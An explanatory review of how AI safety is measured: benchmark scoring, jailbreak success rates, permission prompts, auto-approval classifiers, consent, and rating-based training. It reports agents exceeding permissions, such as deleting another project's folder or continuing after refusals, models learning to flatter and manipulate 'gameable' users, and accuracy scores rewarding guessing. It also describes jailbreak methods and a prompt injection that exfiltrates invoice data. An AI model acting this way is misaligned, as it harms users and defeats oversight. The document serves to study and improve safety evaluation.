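Adding harmless cases to a test does not help much if the scoring formula gives them little weight. In July 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues found this problem when they audited four benchmarks for AI agents (*Safety, or Just Capability?*). One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to classify 571 records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. The correct answer is "unsafe" for 52.7 per cent of the records.

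R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without reading anything. It finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply p, the share of records that are unsafe. Therefore

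F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = (2 × 0.527) / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models that produced usable answers scored lower than this, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97 per cent of the safe records, more than any other model, but missed enough unsafe ones that its F1 was only 0.702. Labelling every record unsafe would score higher if a larger share of the records were unsafe, reaching 0.947 at 90 per cent.

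Balanced accuracy removes this advantage. It is the average of recall and specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores

(1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

A program that always answers "safe" also scores 0.5. On this measure o3-mini scores 0.76, well above that. Llama-3.1-8B scores only 0.52 because it labelled nearly every record unsafe, including 96 per cent of the safe ones.

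Balanced accuracy still weights the two error rates equally, which may not suit a particular use. A hospital might accept many false alarms to avoid one missed danger, while a company running a customer-service system might not. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the counts of all four outcomes (correct and incorrect verdicts on safe and unsafe records) so that readers can apply their own weights.

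Even a perfect score on R-Judge would show only that a model recognises unsafe behaviour in others. AgentHarm, also audited, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, at 0.89 out of 1, but one of the worst scores, 0.32, on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent ignores malicious instructions planted in the information it reads. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show how often the model refused and how often it lacked the ability to finish.

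The audit also shows how easily a small sample of models can mislead. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm scores and specificity on R-Judge, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and clearing harmless records. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

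### What an attack success rate depends on

Many safety tests use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The attack success rate depends on which prompts the testers use, how many attempts they allow and who judges the replies, so it is harder to compare between systems than it seems. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies problems with all three in published work.

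Some of the prompts aren't harmful. One widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. It also has ten prompts about political activities, which its creators said OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one of the ten and clearly wouldn't for two, and that the other seven were borderline. A model that gives helpful answers to harmless prompts still gets a high attack success rate.

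The number of attempts can matter more than the attack. One study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its new method and 0.31 for an established rival. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 replies to each prompt and kept the one most likely to succeed. The rival got one reply per prompt. If a single attempt works only 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is

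1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent Llama 2 7B each harmful prompt 50 times without a jailbreak, at a setting that makes replies more random. They counted a prompt as successful if any reply was, and the success rate was 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 0.88 on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a slightly different judge. Repetition alone may account for much of that method's apparent success.

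Judges can also make more mistakes on one system than on another. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both system A and system B, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of replies from each:

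| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe than A, although the two are equally vulnerable. Similarly, researchers who tested Anthropic's Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system, which also lets evaluators correct the measured rates statistically.

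### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

Attack success rates can be more informative when compared with what happens without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They sent 264 requests, covering 11 kinds of hazard, to eight open-weight systems, first in plain form and then disguised in various ways using known jailbreak techniques. The benchmark's resilience gap is the increase in unsafe replies from the plain to the disguised requests.

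Unsafe replies rose from 11.08 per cent for plain requests to 18.65 per cent for disguised ones. For requests about violent crimes, they rose from 1.56 to 16.67 per cent, so a model that nearly always refuses a plain request may still answer a disguised one. Attacks that used role-play or a fixed template worked best, drawing unsafe replies 35.7 per cent of the time. The team chose requests that had already drawn unsafe replies from at least two of 12 systems, so the plain-request figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

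Three systems (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. They may have failed to understand some of the disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to decode their replies. They may also have recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused whatever the request was. A developer could train a model to do this, and it would then refuse even harmless requests written in that style. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading safety scores together with capability scores, because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

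MLCommons keeps its attack prompts secret, partly to stop developers from tuning their systems to them. But models often recognise tests even when the prompts are secret, so good behaviour on a benchmark is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

The judge's errors also cast doubt on the results. On a sample of replies labelled by people, the judge missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. At that rate of false flags, even a perfectly safe system would get an unsafe rate of 37.9 per cent, but the highest overall figure on the benchmark was 18.65 per cent. The judge's error rates on the benchmark must therefore have been different, so nobody can work out the true unsafe rates from these figures.

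Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-reply rates as precise, but consider the judge stable enough to compare systems. Such comparisons are valid only if the judge's errors are similar for each system, and they acknowledge that this may not be true. The resilience gap has the same weakness, because replies to disguised requests are harder to judge.

### The same replies under different scorers

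Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much the choice of scorer matters. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning a judge model with its instructions and pass mark. They paired every set of prompts with every scorer and tested 13 open models on all 25 pairs. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that reply.

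The replies to one set of prompts, from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions, received these ratings:

| Scorer | Share of replies rated unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench scorer requires specific harmful detail. A developer who can choose the scorer can therefore report that either 12 per cent or 97 per cent of the same set of replies are unsafe.

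Across the study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with typical standard deviations of 0.155 and 0.099 respectively. This was true of only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

The safest and least safe models moved much less in the ranking than those in the middle. The researchers excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it hardly distinguished between models. In every remaining combination, Gemma-2-9B stayed among the three safest, while a middle-ranked model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine places out of 13. These benchmarks can identify very safe and very unsafe models, but a developer choosing between two average ones could get opposite answers from different tests.

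Agreement also depended on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how similarly different benchmarks ranked models for the same harm with how similarly a single benchmark ranked them for different harms. If the benchmarks measure distinct harms well, the first correlation should be higher. It was slightly higher for fraud (0.842 against 0.813) but far lower for privacy (0.290 against 0.685), so a model's privacy ranking depended mostly on which benchmark the testers used. Only four of the ten harm categories passed this test, all by small margins.

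Many of the disputed replies discussed a harmful subject without clearly helping anyone do harm. One prompt, for example, asked how data breaches can expose private information. Some scorers treat any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others look for usable steps. Prompts from HarmEval caused the most disagreement. HarmEval includes only prompts with a Perspective API toxicity score of at least 0.7, but a toxic-sounding question does not necessarily have a clearly harmful answer.

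### Safety scores and general capability

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable, and a developer could then present that gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper, which found that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One of these, BBQ, asks questions designed to reveal social bias, and one of its scores is the share of correct answers. Models' rankings on that score resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report only this bias result for new commercial models, so an apparent reduction in bias may only reflect better reasoning.

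Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the scoring formula. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge scores with results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The correlation was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for specificity. Models with higher MMLU scores were better at spotting unsafe records but hardly better at recognizing safe ones.

Tests of what models do, as opposed to what they can recognise, show a weaker and less consistent link:

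- *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents tend towards dangerous actions, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of chatbot quality.
- Wang and colleagues tested whether models avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models did worse among the first 21 models, with a correlation of −0.44, but this shrank to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40.
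- In the same study, the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the sample grew from 21 to 41 models.

Capability therefore explains some safety scores much better than others. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because recognising a danger takes knowledge. But a developer who claims to have improved safety should show that the score rose by more than the model's general progress would predict.

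Benchmarks for the same safety concept also often disagree. Desai and colleagues found that the correlations between the benchmarks' rankings were often weak. Some benchmarks may be invalid, or they may measure different aspects of a broad concept such as bias. Either way, a result on one benchmark is poor evidence about the whole concept.

### Harmful content that scores well

Toxicity classifiers can miss harmful text when someone changes its spelling or wording. A company that has to keep its toxicity score low can exploit this to lower its score without reducing harm. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, May 2026) analyses the problem for online platforms, whose regulators in Britain and the European Union increasingly treat such scores as evidence of compliance.

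In their model, an auditor scores everything a platform recommends from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The platform passes if the average score, weighted by how often it shows each item, is no higher than a fixed budget. The platform can also choose between variants of the same content, such as a paraphrased post or a video with a different caption.

Suppose a harmful post scores 0.85, or 0.10 after rewording, and the budget is 0.20. The platform can show everyone the reworded version and pass, although everything it shows is harmful.

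#### The repair

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping variants with the same meaning into a class and giving every variant the highest score in its class. Both versions of the post then score 0.85, so the platform gains nothing by switching between them. The platform can lower its score only by showing less of the harmful content.

They prove that this is the mildest repair that gives all variants in a class the same score without lowering any variant's score. Any such shared score must be at least as high as the highest original score in the class. Giving each variant the class average would also remove the incentive to switch, but it would lower the score of content that the classifier had correctly flagged.

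The repair also gives the auditor a guarantee. Let H be the share of exposure that is harmful and M the average repaired score. Coverage, written α, is the lowest score that any harmful class receives. Every harmful item adds at least α to the average in proportion to its exposure, so M is at least αH, and therefore

H ≤ M / α

With a budget of 0.20 and coverage of 0.85, harmful exposure can be at most 0.20/0.85, or about 0.235. Without the repair, the lowest score of any harmful variant in the example is 0.10, so the bound rises to 0.20/0.10, or 2.0. That bound is useless because exposure is a share and can never exceed 1.

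Burnat and Davidson also calculated what a platform would do if it maximised its own benefit within the budget, using a catalogue of four harmless items and three harmful classes:

| Scoring rule | Coverage | Upper limit on harmful exposure | Harmful exposure the platform chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.10 | 2.0 | 1.000 |
| Class average | 0.475 | 0.421 | 0.146 |
| Class maximum | 0.85 | 0.235 | 0.074 |

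Harmful exposure under the class maximum is well below the guaranteed limit, partly because harmless items also have small scores that use up the budget. In 500 randomly generated catalogues, harmful exposure averaged 1.00 with the original scores and 0.116 with the class maximum.

#### Limits of the guarantee

All these results come from synthetic data. Burnat and Davidson built the catalogues so that each harmful class had one high-scoring variant and one low-scoring variant that was slightly more profitable. They also tested a version with sentences from HateCheck, a public set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers, but invented the scores. The proof doesn't depend on these choices, but these results don't show how large the coverage would be on a real platform. If the classifier gave every variant in some harmful class a score of 0.05 or less, the limit at the same budget would be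 at least 4, and the repair would not help.

The guarantee also assumes a fixed protocol, in which the auditor publishes the variants and classes beforehand. It does not cover a platform that invents variants outside the published rules or lobbies the auditor to change the classes.

It may be hard to agree on the classes. "I hate women" and "I despise women" clearly belong together, but other paraphrases may be milder or remove a threat. Small differences can also add up. If A seems equivalent to B, and B to C, the protocol puts all three in one class, even if A and C are not equally harmful. Stricter rules avoid such mistakes but can put a low-scoring harmful variant in a class of its own. In one of Burnat and Davidson's tests, this reduced coverage from 0.85 to 0.10 and lowered the value of the guarantee.

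To allow for wrong labels, they add an error term η:

H ≤ M / α + η

With a budget of 0.20, coverage of 0.90 and η of 0.18, the limit rises from 0.222 to 0.402. The error limit η has to hold for each variant separately, so people have to check every variant the platform might show. An auditor cannot set η from the average rate of disagreement between human raters, because the platform could show only the few variants that the auditor has labelled wrongly.

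## Measuring consent

Consent makes acceptable what would otherwise be a wrong, such as reading someone's email or copying their voice. But saying yes is not always enough. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace the conditions for valid consent through medical ethics and the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR. Four of them matter here:

- Information. The person understands what they are agreeing to and what may follow from it.
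- Freedom. The person is able to decide and can refuse without pressure.
- Specificity. The agreement covers a stated purpose, and a new purpose needs a new agreement.
- Withdrawal. The person can change their mind, and under the GDPR this must be as easy as agreeing was.

The usual stand-ins for consent are clicks on permission prompts, ratings that users give afterwards, and recorded agreements to the use of data.

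### Permission clicks

Many AI agents that write software ask for approval before they delete files, send data or run programs on a user's computer. A click on "allow" looks like good evidence of consent, because the user sees the request before anything happens and can refuse it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. This is weak evidence that people think about plans but approve prompts without thinking, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful reader would approve too.

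Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) stopped it. When it appeared early in a session, about 17 per cent stopped it, but after 50 or more prompts only about 5 per cent did.

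Anthropic was justifying a product change that replaced most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a careless click and might have looked harder at a command that threatened their own work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

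According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off. An approval rate calculated only from answered prompts omits the actions taken without a prompt.

### Why repeated approval is not preference

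Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission prompts and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the survey's permission questions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may be less attentive than they reported.

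In the interviews, one person said they had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring as similar requests kept coming. Another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that tools should not treat it as a stable preference. A tool that learned from these approvals would keep acting on permission that users gave only because they were tired or rushed.

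Refusals are ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new method respected the refusals. Someone who clicks "deny" may object to one command or to the whole approach, and the click does not record which.

Even an attentive user may lack the information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do, and some reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises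 whatever code the script contains. People chose which incidents to report, so these figures do not show how common each problem is.

The design of a prompt can also limit a person's freedom to refuse. *The Privacy Placebo* (Guo and Wei, 2026) measures the scrolling, waiting, keyboard loops and hidden controls that visitors to 500 websites must get through before a consent banner gives them an alternative to "accept all". The measure covers only effort, not whether visitors understand the choice or whether their consent is legally valid, so a banner with a prominent "reject" button and misleading text could still score well.

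### Narrower permissions

One response to approval fatigue is to let users grant lasting but narrower permissions. The usual "always allow" button applies to a whole tool, so a user who clicks it to allow file searches in a sales folder may unknowingly allow searches of every private document on the computer.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a system called ConLeash that gives each permission a boundary with four parts: where the agent may get data, where it may send them, how sensitive they may be, and what the action may do. If φ describes a new action and φ′ a boundary that the user has approved, ConLeash allows the action without asking when

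φ ⊑ φ′

This means no part of φ goes beyond the corresponding part of φ′, so another search of the sales folder needs no prompt, but a search of the home directory does. Users can also state absolute rules in plain language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone.

Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They chose "always allow" in 46.3 per cent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 per cent with the ordinary prompts. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. Before the trial, 13 of the 16 had said that they used "always allow" simply to dismiss prompts. Some may have used ConLeash's narrower "always allow" for the same reason, so its popularity does not show that they understood more. Its advantage is that a careless click grants less permission.

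Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions in which agents crossed an earlier boundary 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these crossings, while a standing permission for the tool detected none. However, the researchers identified the crossings using ConLeash's own definition of a boundary, so the result shows that the system applies this definition well. It does not show that users would have objected to all 291 actions.

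Asking users to set rules in advance can also fail. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action did. They had set most of the rules to "ask me", so they still had to answer prompts, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach.

### Approval by consequence

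Narrow permissions do not help when each step is allowed but the steps together do something the user has forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file and ask for approval to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the approval request gives no sign that the file contains more than the totals.

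Their alternative, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, shows the user's original restriction and the exact action, and states the combined effect, which in this case is that the attachment contains data built from the raw invoices. The user then judges whether this breaks the restriction. The ledger relies on a monitor's record of files and actions, which the agent cannot change by misdescribing what it did.

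Hossain and colleagues assigned 80 volunteers to four interfaces, with 20 people using each. Every participant judged six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log in time order, with the user's restriction | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
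| Cumulative ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so the difference in their results reflects how the facts were organised. After statistical adjustment, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger may therefore be no better than a good log. For violations that depended on several linked steps, participants using either one approved 7 of 30.

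With the ordinary prompt, participants stopped 45 per cent of unsafe requests here, much better than in Anthropic's experiment. The tasks were different, and these participants also had more reason to pay attention because half of all requests were unsafe. In ordinary work almost every request is harmless, and few people will spend 33 seconds on each. The ledger also depends on its monitor, which detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test, and users do not see the connections it misses.

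YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them at the end of the task. Users can then judge the actual effects and reverse them, which an ordinary prompt does not allow. Being able to reverse changes matters because, in their reports where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the damage could not be fully repaired. But YoloFS cannot undo the leak of a password, so it prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. Users may also approve a long list of finished changes without reading it.

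### A classifier in the user's place

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an AI classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent could use them to argue that the user had implicitly agreed. The classifier checks each action against rules about danger, then looks for signs that the user authorised it.

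The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected six that it allowed. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to these modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

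The classifier is worse at judging consent than at protecting against harm. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, it let 17 per cent of the actions through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it could wrongly treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such apparent consent "approval-shaped evidence". It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems.

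Li and colleagues found a much larger gap when they replayed their 50 sessions through auto mode, which stopped only 6 of the 291 actions (2.1 per cent) that exceeded the user's earlier permission. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted another project's folder, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary local file operation. Auto mode was not designed to track earlier permissions, so this is not a fair test of its general quality. But it shows that a classifier can be good at recognising danger and still miss most breaches of consent.

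A classifier's estimate that a user would agree is not the user's agreement. The user may have consented to let the classifier decide, by choosing auto mode with a fair understanding of its errors and the ability to switch it off. That is harder to assume when auto mode is the default, as it became for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026, except for users who had set another mode. Developers who use such classifiers should record the classifiers' decisions separately from human approvals, because a combined log could show near-total approval of actions that no person had seen.

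### Ratings given afterwards

Chatbots rarely ask permission before giving advice, and their developers often learn what users want from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because a rating comes after the reply, it cannot authorise it. At best, a thumbs-up shows that the user would have agreed to the reply had they known what it would be, and only if they understood the reply and its consequences when they rated it.

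Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their view of reality, replacing their value judgements or leading them to act against their own values. For instance, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy, pronounce a partner "toxic" or write all of a user's romantic messages. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations sampled, with distorted reality the most common.

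The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

The pattern changed when there were signs that users had actually made value judgements or taken actions that were not their own, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. The thumbs-up rates for these conversations were well below average. But where users had adopted false beliefs, the rate stayed above average, probably because they did not know the beliefs were false. The ratings therefore reflected only the harm that users had noticed.

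This evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a less disempowering reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. And some users may really want an AI to decide for them, which alone doesn't make their choice invalid.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model did not show the apparent bias of the raw ratings, but it did little to reduce disempowering answers.

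### Training on approval

Training on such ratings can make a model sycophantic, so that it flatters users or agrees with them even when this makes its answers less accurate. The best-known case is the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, days after releasing it. That May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial could not reliably expose the problem because it also depended on whether users liked the model.

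Models can also learn which users are easiest to please in harmful ways. In 2025 experiments, Williams and colleagues trained models on simulated feedback from users, some of whom were "gameable", meaning they rewarded advice that felt good but would hurt them later. Even when few users were gameable, the models learned to single them out and behaved acceptably with everyone else.

Average ratings can almost completely hide a model's manipulation of a small group of users. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are gameable, and a model raises their approval from 50 to 100 per cent by encouraging bad decisions. If nobody else's rating changes, average approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement.

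*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended these experiments to 11 models and three settings: therapy, general advice and political questions. Half of the simulated users were gameable. In one exchange, an aspiring fashion model seeking validation asked whether to start smoking to stay thin. The trained system replied that she would be "a fool not to try". But it advised a more cautious user, a tired new parent, to look for healthy ways to manage stress.

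Larger models exploited gameable users less in the therapy setting (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84), but more when giving general advice (+0.81) or answering political questions (+0.72). The therapy prompts assigned the model the role of therapist and described the user as vulnerable, which seems to have made larger models more cautious. In the other two settings, models had to infer what would please a user from the user's writing style, and larger models were better at this. When the researchers made the advice setting more like the therapy one, the correlation moved towards the therapy result.

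Testing a model before training would not have revealed the danger. Three models from the same family started the therapy experiment with no measurable difference in how they treated the two groups, but one of them later exploited gameable users more than much smaller models did. Most safety benchmarks also failed to predict exploitation. A sycophancy benchmark predicted it for general advice but not for therapy.

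The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and another language model played the users, so the results may not carry over to current systems or real people. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful a model's replies to gameable users were than its replies to others. A developer who trains on ratings could still usefully make the same comparison with simulated users, instead of relying on average approval.

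Thumbs-up reactions are biased, so developers can keep them out of the direct reward, as Nie and colleagues did at Meta. Developers can also ask users to rate advice again once they know how it turned out, although this does not help people who never discover that a belief was false.

### Agreement to data use

Developers also record consent when people let them collect data for training. The share of people who agree is easy to calculate, but it gives little information about what they agreed to. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a "consent gap" between agreeing to data collection and agreeing to what a model later produces from that data.

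The gap arises first because people consent to specific uses. Suppose a voice actor provides recordings for a company to produce audiobooks. A model trained on them may also be able to imitate the actor endorsing a politician or giving financial advice. The actor agreed to the recordings and to one use of them, and could not have foreseen every sentence the model might speak.

A developer can also infer things that a person never disclosed. The American retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant. In a widely reported case, Target sent advertisements for baby products to a teenager before her father knew that she was pregnant. Customers who knew that the shop recorded their purchases would not necessarily have expected it to infer a pregnancy from them.

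Withdrawing consent is harder still, because a recording that a company deletes from its files has already influenced the model's weights. Removing that influence may require retraining the model. Some methods reduce the retraining needed by dividing the training data into parts, so that developers retrain only the part of the system that used the deleted data. None of these methods can recall generated audio that someone has already shared. A company that builds on another developer's model may not have the original data or know whose consent to seek for a new use.

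Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an "autonomy trap", in which agreeing now restricts a person's choices later. Someone who shares their financial history may help build the system that refuses them a loan.

The argument is conceptual, and its strongest claim, that generative AI makes informed consent impossible, goes too far. People can agree to a category of use without foreseeing every instance, as patients do when they agree to an operation whose exact course nobody can predict. A developer can also promise to keep a model within the agreed category. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over how their voices are used, but it is unclear how well the agreements will protect actors.

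Such a promise gives developers something better to measure than the number of people who clicked "I agree". They could record the purpose each person accepted, then test how often the model produces outputs outside that purpose, for example by asking the audiobook voice to endorse a candidate. They could also measure how long a withdrawal takes to reach every model trained on the data. Legal compliance does not replace these checks, because the GDPR allows some uses of personal data on grounds other than consent.

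## Measuring reliability by accuracy and stated confidence

Developers often measure a model's reliability by how many questions it answers correctly, or by how closely its stated confidence matches its results (its calibration). A model can raise its accuracy by guessing whenever it is unsure. It can also achieve perfect calibration by giving worthless answers and stating zero confidence in them. Combining accuracy and calibration in one reward can prevent both problems, but only if the penalties are the right size.

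### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, a random date still has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer.

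The paper also explains why models have to guess at so many facts. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In a simplified setting, the share of arbitrary facts it then gets wrong is at least roughly the share that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to abstain, but developers who choose between versions by accuracy will tend to reject the version that abstains.

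On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

They also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below follow from the scores in the paper:

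| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The remedy lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 7 points and its error rate by 30 points. Many users would welcome that change, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models.

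Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same criticism of accuracy scores for factual knowledge, but points out that in other work, such as coding new features, it is useful to make attempts that might fail.

### Penalties for wrong answers

An evaluator can discourage guessing by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the penalty should be

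L = t / (1 − t)

For a threshold of 75 per cent, L is 3. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of being right, answering earns it 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. If the chance is 70 per cent, answering loses it 0.2 points on average, so it should abstain.

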